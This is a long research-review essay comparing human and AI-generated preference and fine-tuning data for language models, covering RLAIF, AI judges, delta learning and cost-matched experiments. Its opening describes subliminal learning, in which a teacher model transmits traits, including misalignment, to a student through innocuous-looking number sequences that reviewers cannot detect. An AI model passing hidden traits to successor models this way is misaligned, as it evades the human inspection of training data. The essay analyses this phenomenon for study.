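A teacher model can pass some traits to a student model through text unrelated to those traits. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. Misalignment, a general tendency towards harmful behaviour, spread in the same way.

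A version of the work appeared in Nature in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. According to Nature Asia's summary, the mechanism is still unclear, and simple traits such as a favourite animal or tree may not be a good guide to more complex ones. The examples involve a teacher and a student built from the same model, such as two copies of GPT-4.1. This arrangement is common in companies that use their current model to write training data for the next version.

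Inspection doesn't catch this kind of transmission, which matters when comparing the quality of human and AI-generated data. A reviewer can reject a reply that praises owls but would find nothing to reject in "845, 778, 982". Closeness between writer and student seems to make replies better training data, but it may also make this transmission easier. Human writers have biases too, but those could reach the model only through what the text says or how it says it.

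Researchers disagree about how far subliminal learning extends. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA fine-tuning. Other researchers have reproduced it in open Gemma models. It also occurs reliably with GPT-4.1, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the GPT-4.1 results can't show whether LoRA is responsible. If the paper is right, developers who update all of a model's parameters have less reason to worry.

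### Loss of variety

A model's output is less varied than the human text it learned from, because rare facts and phrasings come up less often than they should. If the next model learns only from that output, it loses a little more, and so on. This is model collapse. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, give the standard result for linear regression, a model simple enough to analyse exactly:

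$$E_{\text{test}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T - d - 1} \times n$$

Each generation of the model learns only from the output of the one before. The error on new data depends on the noise $\sigma^2$, the number of inputs $d$, the number of training examples $T$ and the number of generations $n$. With ten inputs, 111 examples and a noise of 1, each generation adds 0.1 to the error, so the error grows without limit.

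The formula assumes that developers discard the original data at each generation. Zhu and colleagues cite 2024 work by Gerstgrasser and others showing that the error stays below a fixed limit if developers keep the real data and add the AI-generated data to it. Each new batch is then a smaller share of the whole, so its errors have less effect.

Zhu and colleagues' own experiments show something similar within a single generation. They trained language models from scratch on human text, AI-generated text and mixtures of the two, then measured perplexity on 22 kinds of mostly human text, from books to patents. Average perplexity on the two halves of this set was 21 and 23 for models trained only on human text, and 52 and 48 for those trained only on AI-generated text. For every mixture, both averages were below 29. Results got steadily worse as the share of AI-generated text rose, but most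 of the decline came from removing the last of the human text.

These experiments concern the first round of training. Post-training starts with a model that has already learned from human text, and it is partly meant to narrow the model's range of responses, since an assistant should answer fairly consistently. Lambert therefore regards collapse mainly as a risk of training repeatedly on one model's unfiltered, repetitive output. Mixing in human data, using several different teachers, removing duplicates and filtering for quality largely prevent it. A dataset that is safe from collapse can still lack something people would have added, so it is a separate question whether including a few human-written replies in a large AI-generated fine-tuning set improves the assistant.

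## Who says which reply is better

The developers of Llama 2 moved their paid annotators from writing replies to judging them once the model could write good replies itself. A language model can also do the judging. In principle, judging is the easiest part of post-training for comparing people with AI, because researchers can keep the same prompts and replies and change only the labels, but few studies do this.

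### From a prompt to a label

Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 L, the largest model in a Google family from 2023, to choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. The short version of the model's instructions contains only the question of which summary is better, while the detailed version resembles a guideline for human annotators and defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The model first writes an assessment of both summaries on these four points, which is then added to the prompt for the choice itself.

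As described earlier, the label comes from the judge's probabilities, averaged over both orders. Say the judge gives A a probability of 0.75 when A comes first and 0.45 when it comes second. The average is 0.60, so the label is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. If $d$ is the difference between the rewards for A and B, the reward model's penalty for this pair is

$$-0.6 \log \sigma(d) - 0.4 \log\big(1 - \sigma(d)\big)$$

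which is lowest when $\sigma(d) = 0.6$, or $d \approx 0.41$. With a human label for A, by contrast, the penalty keeps falling as $d$ grows, however close the choice was.

Swapping the order of the replies matters most when the judge is a small model. PaLM 2 L chose the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, while PaLM 2 XS, the smallest model in the family, did so for 56%. Averaging the two judgments removes the bias from these pairs, but it tends to leave a label near 0.5, from which the reward model learns very little.

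The size of the judge also made more difference than the wording of the prompt. On summaries, PaLM 2 L's choice matched the human label 76.1% of the time with the plainest prompt and 78.0% with the best one, while PaLM 2 XS's matched only 62.7% of the time. With the best prompts, agreement was 69.1% for helpful dialogue and 72.1% for harmless dialogue. Asking for reasons usually raised agreement. Worked examples raised it only for harmlessness, and eight of them cut agreement on summaries to 69.8%. Averaging over 16 sets of randomly varied reasons also lowered agreement.

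The judge's 78% agreement with human annotators is slightly above the 73% to 77% that earlier work found among human annotators on the summaries, but Lee and colleagues measured it only on pairs where the human annotator had been confident. The judge would presumably do worse on close calls.

### RLAIF against RLHF

The main experiment compared human labels with PaLM 2 L's labels for the same pairs. It used 92,000 existing human comparisons of summaries, and more than 40,000 each for helpful and harmless dialogue from HH-RLHF. The chat models being trained were copies of PaLM 2 XS. People ranked the final models' summaries and helpful replies, and marked each reply in the harmlessness test as harmful or harmless.

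| Task | Measure | Result | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | RLAIF's win rate over SFT | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries | RLHF's win rate over SFT | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries | RLAIF's win rate over RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue | RLAIF's win rate over SFT | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue | RLHF's win rate over SFT | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue | RLAIF's win rate over RLHF | 52% | 50% |
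| Harmless dialogue | Harmless replies, SFT | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue | Harmless replies, RLHF | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless dialogue | Harmless replies, RLAIF | 88% | 91% |

On summaries and helpful dialogue, the study detected no difference in quality between models trained with human labels and those trained with AI labels. All its human evaluations together used about 2,000 prompts, with three raters each. If one comparison used 500 of them, it could miss a true gap of about three points. Much of the gain on summaries came from length, since both methods made summaries over a fifth longer. This affected RLAIF and RLHF almost equally, so it doesn't distort the comparison between them.

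The 12-point lead on harmlessness is the most striking result and the hardest to interpret, because each reply counted only as harmful or harmless. A model that refused every request would have scored 100%, so the table can't show whether training on AI labels improved the model's judgment or just made it more cautious.

People made the final comparisons, which rules out the worst biases of AI judges. (An AI judge did help to choose which saved version of each model to test, including the RLHF models. This could have helped RLAIF slightly.)

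The human labels were clearly better by another measure, which was how often a reward model trained on them predicted human choices in unseen pairs. For summaries, it did so 79.3% of the time, against 74.2% for the reward model trained on AI labels. The figures were 76.0% and 67.8% for helpful dialogue, and 72.1% and 69.7% for harmless dialogue. Yet the chat models trained with the AI-label reward models did as well as those trained with the human-label ones, or better.

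This may be partly because the unseen pairs came from the same annotation projects as the human training labels. A reward model can score well on those pairs by learning the annotators' habits, which other people may not share. Lee and colleagues found a similar mismatch between two sets of AI labels for summaries. A reward model trained on labels from the plain prompt reached 77.9% accuracy, and one trained on labels from the detailed prompt reached 74.2%, but people preferred the summaries produced using the second reward model 59% of the time. So a developer who compares human and AI labels by reward-model accuracy alone may pick the wrong ones.

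The trained model beat SFT on 68% of summaries even when the judge, PaLM 2 XS, was no larger than the model in training. Direct-RLAIF, in which the same judge scores replies during training, beat SFT on 74%. One likely reason is that it doesn't use a reward model, which learns from replies written before training starts and becomes less reliable as the chat model's replies change.

Lee and colleagues also trained a reward model on the human and AI labels together. The policy trained with it won 71% of comparisons with SFT, not significantly different from the 74% for human labels alone. But the AI labels covered the same pairs as the human ones, so they could add little new information.

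### Comparing whole datasets

Lee and colleagues tested a single small model family. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked at far more data in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They used DPO to train a separate copy of TÜLU 2 13B, an open model that had already gone through SFT, on each of 14 preference datasets. They then tested the copies on 11 benchmarks in six categories. The table shows some of the results.

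| Preference data | Who labelled it | Pairs | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| Nectar | GPT-4 | 180,099 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
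| Chatbot Arena (2024) | People | 34,269 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | GPT-4 | 19,465 | 57.7 | 89.5 | 46.3 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | People | 9,686 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |

AI-labelled data scored higher, and size doesn't explain the gap. When Ivison and colleagues cut HH-RLHF to the size of UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF still scored 57.8 to UltraFeedback's 61.0. But the datasets differ in almost every other way. HH-RLHF has crowdworkers' conversations with Anthropic's 2022 models, while UltraFeedback has prompts from many sources and replies from many models. The format of the judgments also differs, because GPT-4 scored UltraFeedback's replies on several qualities separately. Averaging those scores to choose the winner gave 61.0, while using GPT-4's single overall score gave 60.3.

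The effect of human preference data depends a lot on who judges the replies. Training on votes from Chatbot Arena's visitors improved instruction following almost as much as training on UltraFeedback did, but the safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1. Ivison and colleagues infer that these volunteers tend to prefer more toxic replies. Paid annotators following a safety guideline would have labelled many of those pairs differently, and both sets of labels would count as human data.

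Ivison and colleagues built three subsets of UltraFeedback with 10,000 prompts each, one with replies only from strong models, one from middling models and one from weak models. Models trained on them had average scores of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, respectively. So the quality of the replies mattered little, as long as GPT-4 had marked which were better.

The last two rows of the table come closest to a fair comparison, since both sets come from the same project and use the same kind of prompts and replies. Training on GPT-4's labels gave a score 0.7 points higher, but used twice as many pairs. Neither set changed the model's score by more than 0.6 points, so this is weak evidence either way.

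### The same instructions, labelled by people and by GPT-4

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), whose project produced those labels, ran a better test in *AlpacaFarm*. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 of Alpaca's examples and had it write two replies to each of another 10,000 instructions. Sixteen crowdworkers, chosen because they agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of a set of test questions, picked the better reply in each pair. GPT-4 did the same for the AI-labelled version of the data.

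Dubois and colleagues then trained reward models on the labels and used PPO (proximal policy optimization), the standard algorithm for the reinforcement learning step of RLHF. People compared each final model with Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the time, on 805 instructions.

| Labels | Win rate over Davinci003, human raters |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 44% |
| Crowdworkers | 55% |
| GPT-4, one prompt | 50% |
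| 13 simulated annotators, with a quarter of the labels flipped | 43% |

GPT-4's labels produced about half the gain that human labels did. The standard error of each win rate is about 1.8 points, so the 95% interval for the five-point gap is roughly zero to ten points. The gap is probably real but could be small.

The human labels also had an advantage because the raters seem to have come from the same small pool of crowdworkers who supplied the training labels, so the model trained on those labels had learned to please the people who tested it. Those crowdworkers liked long replies, for instance, and training more than doubled the average length. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the human labels came from older projects and different people did the rating. This may be one reason human labels won here but only tied in that study. Another is that Lee and colleagues averaged over both orders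 and kept the judge's probabilities.

The last row of the table comes from an attempt by Dubois and colleagues to imitate human inconsistency. They wanted a cheap substitute for crowdworkers, so they varied the model and the prompt and flipped 25% of the verdicts at random. As with real human labels, the chat model improved for a while as training raised its reward, then got worse because it was exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The added inconsistency also made the labels useless for training a good model. GPT-4 with a single prompt was much more consistent, with one verdict differing from the majority of three others only 10% of the time, compared with 35% for a crowdworker.

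Crowdworkers' labels were noisier but produced the better model. GPT-4 predicted the majority verdict of three crowdworkers almost as well as another crowdworker did (65% against 66%), so agreement rates wouldn't have shown which labels would produce the better model.

### Specialist human labels

The human labels in these comparisons mostly came from crowdworkers and volunteers. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions labeled the 40,476 comparisons in Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset. They needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and experience as software engineers to judge code. They rated each pair of replies on a six-step scale from "much better" to "much worse", explained the rating in a sentence or two, and could use web search but not language models.

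The developers then kept only the three verdicts on each pair that agreed most closely, and dropped the pair if even those differed widely. Agreement in the finished dataset is very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, partly because of this filtering.

They trained reward models from the same Llama 3.3 70B on this data and on three other datasets:

| Training data | Who labelled it | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
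|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, English parts | People | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual part | People | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | People | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| INF-ORM-Preference | People and AI | 76.3% | 66.9% |
| Skywork-Preference | People and AI | 73.6% | 64.9% |

*(RM-Bench, like JudgeBench, tests whether a reward model scores a correct reply above an incorrect one.)*

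Human labels now come out ahead of mixtures of human and AI labels, the reverse of what Ivison and colleagues found. But the datasets again differ in their prompts and replies as well as their labels. Nobody had an AI judge relabel the HelpSteer3 pairs for this comparison, so the scores can't show how much the specialists contributed. HelpSteer3's developers also point out that leading AI companies were still hiring specialists to label data in 2025, despite having the best models. That evidence is indirect, but it carries some weight because the companies were spending their own money.

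Human labels also had biases here. When both replies were concise, the English reward model scored the correct one higher 84.6% of the time. When only the incorrect reply was padded, the rate fell to 59.8%. For the multilingual model, trained on other annotators' labels, the rate fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%.

Reinforcement learning with the English reward model raised Llama 3.3 70B's score on Arena-Hard from 62.4 to 87.0, while training with the multilingual one raised it only to 69.8. Arena-Hard uses an AI judge, so some of the larger gain may reflect longer replies rather than better ones.

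The annotators' instructions also affected the results. People judging code were told to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on those judgments picked the correct program in 54.8% of JudgeBench's coding pairs, barely better than chance.

### When a better teacher removes the gain

All these studies measure how much preference training improves on SFT, so the quality of the SFT replies matters. Sharma, Keh and colleagues noticed in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) that popular open recipes fine-tuned a model on replies from GPT-3.5 and then used the stronger GPT-4 as the judge. The gain credited to AI feedback might come from using the stronger model.

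The test used about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT and several base models. One version of each model first trained on GPT-3.5's replies to 10% of the prompts, then went through DPO using GPT-4's judgments of replies to the other 90%. Another version trained on GPT-4's replies to every prompt, with no preference data.

With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by AI feedback typically raised the AlpacaEval win rate by more than ten points over SFT alone. But SFT alone on GPT-4's replies matched or beat that two-step procedure for every base model. When GPT-4 was both teacher and judge, the feedback step added little or nothing. Results were similar with Claude in the same roles.

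Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with a toy problem in which a model chooses among 100 actions of varying quality. The student usually picks actions around the 40th percentile and the teacher around the 80th. Perfectly accurate judgments of the student's choices improve the student, but they can reinforce only the actions it already tries. If the student almost never picks an action as good as the teacher's, it improves more by copying the teacher.

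The evaluation favoured SFT in a way the paper doesn't account for. GPT-4 both wrote the training replies and judged the results, and this arrangement causes the most preference leakage. Training on a judge's choices causes much less, so some of plain SFT's apparent strength may come from GPT-4's bias towards its own style. That bias less easily explains why the feedback step added nothing when GPT-4 was also the teacher, because the models with and without that step had both learned from GPT-4's replies.

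This objection is about the value of AI feedback compared with SFT, and it doesn't show that human labels are better than AI ones. It does suggest that the 71% and 73% win rates in the study by Lee and colleagues are partly due to a weak starting point, a model trained to imitate summaries by Reddit users. People preferred the RLAIF and RLHF models' summaries to the Reddit users' summaries about 80% of the time.

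Sharma and colleagues also warn against concluding that human judgments are unnecessary. Like the Llama 2 team, they think people can recognise replies better than those they would write themselves. For a model, though, reading two replies and choosing between them can take more computation than writing one.

### Labels without a judge

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a preference pair can improve a model even if both replies are worse than what the model writes itself, as long as one is better than the other. This is surprising if a judge can reward only what the student already tries, because pairs would then seem to need at least one very good reply.

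Their simplest demonstration measured the number of bold section headings in a reply. Llama 3.2 3B used 5.9 on average. SFT on replies with three headings lowered this to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with the model turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1. The model had learned the direction of the difference within the pairs and moved in that direction far beyond the examples.

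Geng and colleagues show why this can work in a simple classifier, where a model is a direction in a space with many dimensions. The closer its direction is to the ideal one, the more often it is right:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\arccos(\alpha)}{\pi}$$

where $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Take a student with $\alpha = 0.6$, which is right 70% of the time, and two teachers with cosines of 0.3 and 0.1, which are right 60% and 53% of the time. Imitating either teacher would tend to drag the student down. Preference training instead moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. This difference has a component of $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$ along the ideal direction, so it points the right way. The teachers' errors add sideways movement, but in many dimensions that rarely lines up with the student's own errors. For a limited amount of training,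 the student therefore usually improves.

To test this on a real chat model, Geng and colleagues started with the 8-billion-parameter SFT version of Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute's own preference data combined replies from models with up to 72 billion parameters and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o labels. Geng and colleagues kept only the prompts. They used Qwen 2.5 3B to write every winning reply and Qwen 2.5 1.5B to write every losing one, without having a judge check either.

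| Preference data | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 57.2 |
| Original data, with GPT-4o's labels | 63.0 |
| Qwen 3B preferred to Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen replies, with GPT-4o's labels | 62.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B preferred to Qwen 0.5B | 59.3 |

GPT-4o would have chosen the larger model's reply 80.5% of the time, and using GPT-4o's actual choices instead did not improve results on average. The recipe also worked on OLMo 2 7B, another of the institute's models, and the institute later used delta learning for Olmo 3.

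GPT-4o rated samples of the replies from 1 to 5. The gains grew as the gap between winning and losing replies widened, then levelled off once the winners were about 0.55 points better on average. Pairing replies from Qwen 72B with replies from 32B or 14B made the model worse. The researchers suspect that when both replies are much better than the model's own, training the model away from the losing one also suppresses good behaviour.

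This may explain some of the earlier results. In AlpacaFarm, the same model wrote both replies to each instruction, so the gap between them was probably small and TÜLU 2 could learn little from the labels. It would also explain why weak and strong replies from UltraFeedback worked equally well.

Delta learning labels the larger model's reply as better without judging either reply. This rule did as well as a leading AI judge of its time, which challenges the case for both human and AI labels. However, most of the 11 benchmarks have checkable answers, and none measures which reply people prefer. A larger model is correct more often than a smaller one, so size is a good label for correctness. It is a much weaker guide to which of two competent replies is more tactful or funnier.

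### A tiny judge trained on human labels

A developer who wants human preferences can have people label some of the reply pairs and train a small model to label the rest. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, used labeling models with as few as 125 million parameters, about a hundredth the size of the largest models they trained.

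The small model learns to score replies from the human-labelled pairs, exactly as a reward model does. It then picks a winner, $y_w$, and a loser, $y_l$, for each of the remaining pairs. If $s$ is its score for a reply, the pair gets the weight

$$C = 2\,\sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big) - 1$$

and the larger model trains with DPO, with each pair's loss multiplied by its weight. A score difference of 1.5 gives a weight of 0.64. A difference of 0.1 gives only 0.05, so a pair on which the judge is almost undecided hardly counts.

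Afzali and colleagues gave the judge 30% of the human labels in each dataset and compared the result with ordinary DPO on all of them. The score is the share of prompts on which a separate reward model rated the trained model's reply higher than its SFT version's. Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 70.6% across four human preference datasets with the small judge's labels and 65.1% with the full human set. OPT 1.3B, an older model, averaged 68.8% and 66.4%, although it scored two points higher with the human labels on the combined HH-RLHF data. The method scored 70.3% with 20% of the human labels, compared with 69.7% for the full set.

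These judges agreed with the human labels on only 63% to 69% of pairs, yet their labels worked better. The weighting probably explains much of this. Many human comparisons are close calls that another person would decide differently, and the method gives them less weight. Even without weights, training on just the 30% of pairs where the judge was most confident beat training on human labels for all the pairs. But the human labels in the main comparison were unweighted, and a fairer comparison would also give less weight to their doubtful pairs.

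Each result also comes from a single training run, so the 0.6-point lead with 20% of the labels means very little. Each model was compared with its own SFT version, but the SFT replies were chosen using human labels in one case and the small judge in the other. A version that starts better has less room to improve. No person rated any of the replies in these comparisons. The paper also reports gains over "human" labels on UltraFeedback, but GPT-4 supplied those labels.

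The method still needs human labels, but fewer of them. In HH-RLHF, 20% of the data is about 34,000 human comparisons, and the small judge learns people's preferences only from these. It also labels every remaining pair, even when its confidence is low, whereas a developer could send the uncertain pairs back to people.

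## What the same money buys

Banerjee and colleagues kept spending equal, whereas most of the comparisons so far kept the number of examples roughly equal or barely controlled for it.

Three base models (Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) were trained on two tasks, giving helpful replies in conversation and summarising Reddit posts. Each run consisted of SFT on the winning replies, then DPO on the pairs. Every run was done twice, with different samples of the data.

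The main source of human data for helpfulness was the general-purpose part of *HelpSteer3-Preference*. For summaries, it was the TL;DR dataset from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). Paid labellers chose between summaries of under 48 tokens, written by small language models or by the person who wrote the post. So in both datasets, people mainly contributed judgments rather than writing.

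To produce the AI-generated data for one task, the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B wrote a conversation, alternating between a random persona and the assistant, and then wrote two candidates for the assistant's last reply. For the other task, it generated a Reddit post and two summaries of it. Qwen3 32B compared each pair of candidates 32 times, in random order, and the majority choice became the label.

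A third model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, judged the trained models on 2,048 test prompts per task. It compared each trained model's reply with a reference reply that people had preferred in an older comparison, taken from Anthropic's HH-RLHF or from TL;DR.

### From dollars to examples

At $1.30 per human example, $0.0102 per AI-generated conversation and $0.0194 per AI-generated summary pair, the budgets buy very different amounts of data:

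| Budget | Human examples | AI-generated, helpfulness | AI-generated, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | – | – |

Banerjee and colleagues also tested budgets of $200 and $300. They added the $13,000 budget only for human data, to see whether human data would ever match AI-generated data.

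Almost all of the AI cost is for judging. Writing the helpfulness conversations cost $15.56, while judging them cost $1,052.67. A developer who accepted two votes per pair, one in each order, would pay less than a tenth of a cent per pair, so the AI price used here makes the comparison more favorable to human data.

### Fast gains and slow ones

The first few hundred dollars of AI-generated data produced most of the models' improvement on helpfulness, and the first $100 produced most of it on summaries. After that, performance leveled off or fell. When the budget rose to $1,000, Olmo's win rate on helpfulness dropped from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its replies that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

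Human data improved the models very little at the same prices. Models trained on up to $1,000 worth of HelpSteer3 stayed close to the untrained baseline. With $13,000 worth, Llama and Qwen did better than they had at their best with AI-generated data, but Olmo still did worse.

For summarization, the human-written data never matched the AI-generated data. Llama and Olmo's win rates with human-written summaries started near zero and barely changed until the $13,000 tier, where they rose sharply. Llama reached 59%, compared with a best of 72% when trained on AI-generated summaries.

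Qwen could already summarise before any of this training, and a little human data made it worse:

| Human examples | Cost | Qwen's win rate on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

Undoing the damage from a small dataset took about 6,000 human examples. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small dataset disrupts a skill the model already has, and that improving the skill takes more data. Even with 12,000 human examples, Qwen did worse than it had with AI-generated data costing a few hundred dollars.

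Although the comparison was at equal cost, the AI-generated summaries seem to have been better training data per example as well as per dollar. Llama's best result with them came at a budget of $300 or less, which buys at most about 15,500 pairs. That is not many more than the 10,000 human pairs, yet Llama's win rate was 13 points higher. On helpfulness, the AI advantage looks more like a matter of price.

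Why would one curve flatten while the other keeps rising? Manning, the publisher of Lambert's textbook, summarises his rule of thumb that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI-generated preference data is consistent but biased. Noise averages out as examples accumulate and bias doesn't. As a crude model, let the error after $n$ examples be

$$E(n) = b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

where $b$ is the bias of whoever supplies the labels and $s$ is their noise. Take some invented numbers: $b^2 = 0.04$ and $s^2 = 20$ for the AI judge, and $b^2 = 0.01$ and $s^2 = 200$ for people. The AI side's error is 0.042 with 9,800 examples and still 0.040 with 98,000. The human side's error is 0.27 with 769 examples but 0.03 with 10,000. That is roughly the pattern for Llama and Qwen on helpfulness.

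Banerjee and colleagues give a similar explanation, that each new AI-generated example adds less because all of them come from one small generator and one judge. But the two curves cover different ranges. The human curve stops at 10,000 examples, or 12,000 for Qwen's summaries, and $100 already buys nearly that many AI-generated conversations. The human curve might also flatten at 40,000 examples. HelpSteer3's general-purpose part has only about 18,600, so testing this would require commissioning more.

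### Why splitting the budget failed

Banerjee and colleagues also spent $13,000 on mixtures of human and AI-generated data, with 95% to 99% of the money going to human data. For helpfulness, the 95% split buys 9,500 human examples and about 64,000 AI-generated ones. The 99% split buys 9,900 human examples and about 12,700 AI-generated ones, so the AI-generated examples still outnumber the human ones.

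In nearly every case, the mixture did worse than the better of the two sources alone. The oddest case was summarization with Llama, where the win rate was 59% with 10,000 human examples and 72% with AI-generated ones, but between 52% and 56% with every mixture. The mixed runs had almost as many human examples as the all-human run, so adding AI-generated summaries made the model worse, although they worked very well alone.

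The cause may be that mixing the two sources gives the model examples in inconsistent styles. The human summaries are under 48 tokens, while the generator was told to write two or three sentences. Consistency seemed to help in the earlier experiments on who writes the replies. The mixed summarisers wrote the shortest summaries of all, averaging 37 tokens.

The mixtures were also random, whereas Ai2's *Hybrid preferences* describes better results from choosing which comparisons people label. At $13,000, the human share was always large, so these runs don't test adding a few hundred human examples to a big AI-generated dataset.

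### Reddit votes as human preferences

Training on one human source, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), gave worse results than no training at all. SHP has 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments, which nobody labelled specifically for training. According to Stanford's documentation, a comment counts as preferred if it scored higher than another comment on the same post despite being written later. Older comments have had more time to collect votes, so a newer one that scores higher is presumably better.

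All three models fell below their untrained baseline on helpfulness after training on SHP. Banerjee and colleagues had tried to clean the data by keeping only four question-and-answer forums, taking one pair per post and requiring the preferred answer to have more than twice the other's score. Even with this filtering, SHP produced worse results than HelpSteer3.

Reddit scores partly reward jokes, visibility and agreement with the forum. They are also public, and Stanford warns that people tend to vote for comments that already have high scores. But SHP also differs from the other sources in that people wrote all of its replies. SFT on forum comments teaches a model to write like a forum commenter, which could cause much of the failure before DPO starts. Using SHP only for DPO, after SFT on ordinary assistant replies, would show how much of the failure comes from the votes.

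Anthropic's HH-RLHF would be a useful third source because its training conversations resemble the test prompts, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the dataset was used for training. The main text lists it as training data and places its results between those of HelpSteer3 and SHP. According to the appendix, it was used only for evaluation and as a template for the AI-generated conversations. Until the researchers clear this up, it's safer to disregard the HH-RLHF result. The findings for HelpSteer3, TL;DR and SHP don't depend on it.

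### Is $1.30 the right price?

The figure comes from a project with a different purpose, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers a total of at least $60,000 to provoke its models into harmful replies. That is at least $1.33 per conversation based on the roughly 45,000 conversations in the released data, or $1.54 based on the 38,961 in the paper.

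Each of those examples is a whole conversation, usually of one to four turns, and the crowdworker compared two replies after every turn. Five conversations cost $7.50 to $9.50, so each comparison in a four-turn conversation cost only about 40 to 50 cents. That price also covered writing the user's messages, whereas HelpSteer3 took its user messages from existing logs.

Other estimates vary with the difficulty of the work:

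- Lee and colleagues estimated 67 cents for a human comparison of two summaries in 2023, and 6 cents for GPT-4's.
- Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, use 50 cents to a dollar for a human example and 0.1 to 1 cent for an AI one.
- The developers of *Skywork-Reward-V2* paid between 10 and 70 cents per pair. Their annotators took anything from ten seconds to five minutes.
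- *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports 8.3 cents for a person to label a TikTok comment for hate speech and 0.1 cents for GPT-5.2, but this is a much simpler task than comparing replies.

The time a comparison takes gives another check on its cost. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) puts a comparison of two summaries of a book passage at four minutes, including reading the passage, which costs $1 at $15 an hour. *Post-training an LLM with human data* (Bhatia, 2026) describes a project on Prolific, a platform that recruits paid participants, in which 250 people gave five judgments on each of 1,000 pairs. Each person spent about 11 minutes. If they earned the £15 an hour that the project paid for writing, five judgments on a pair cost about 90 cents before fees.

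For HelpSteer3, with its several written judgments per pair and conversations that average over 1,000 tokens, $1.30 is probably too low.

Banerjee and colleagues found the same pattern at prices from $1.00 to $1.60 a human pair, but that range is narrow. At 10 cents a pair, the bottom of Skywork's range, 10,000 human examples would cost $1,000, and human data would beat AI-generated data on helpfulness at that budget for Llama and Qwen. For human data to win at $400, where AI-generated data is already close to its best result, a pair would have to cost 4 cents. Neither price is realistic for careful judgments of long replies. On summaries, 10,000 human examples would have lost in these experiments even if they had been free.

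The $1.30 per example also covers only labour. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that engineering and computing raised the cost of their dataset at least tenfold. An AI pipeline needs engineers too, so this doesn't make human examples ten times more expensive relative to AI ones. Buying human data from a specialist vendor adds further costs. Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000 and expects buyers to throw out much of the early batches. A developer with $1,000 would therefore have to buy the 769 examples through a crowdwork platform.

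### Too little training on the human data

A more serious problem is that the models trained on small human datasets got very little training, because the budget determined the amount of training as well as the amount of data. Every run went through its data twice in batches of 16. That makes about ten updates to the model in each stage with 76 examples, 96 with 769, and more than 12,000 with 98,000.

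This may explain why so many of the human curves start flat. LIMA's 1,000 careful replies were enough to turn a base model into a reasonable assistant, so it is surprising that 769 examples did almost nothing. More passes over the same examples would have been nearly free. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 examples in about an hour on a GPU that rents for $1.75.

More training could shrink the lead of AI-generated data at budgets of $1,000 and below, and this is the easiest objection to test. I wouldn't expect it to erase the lead, because Qwen's summaries were still worse than the untrained model's after 3,000 human examples and about 375 updates per stage, but this is a guess based on one model and one task.

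### What a better generator would change

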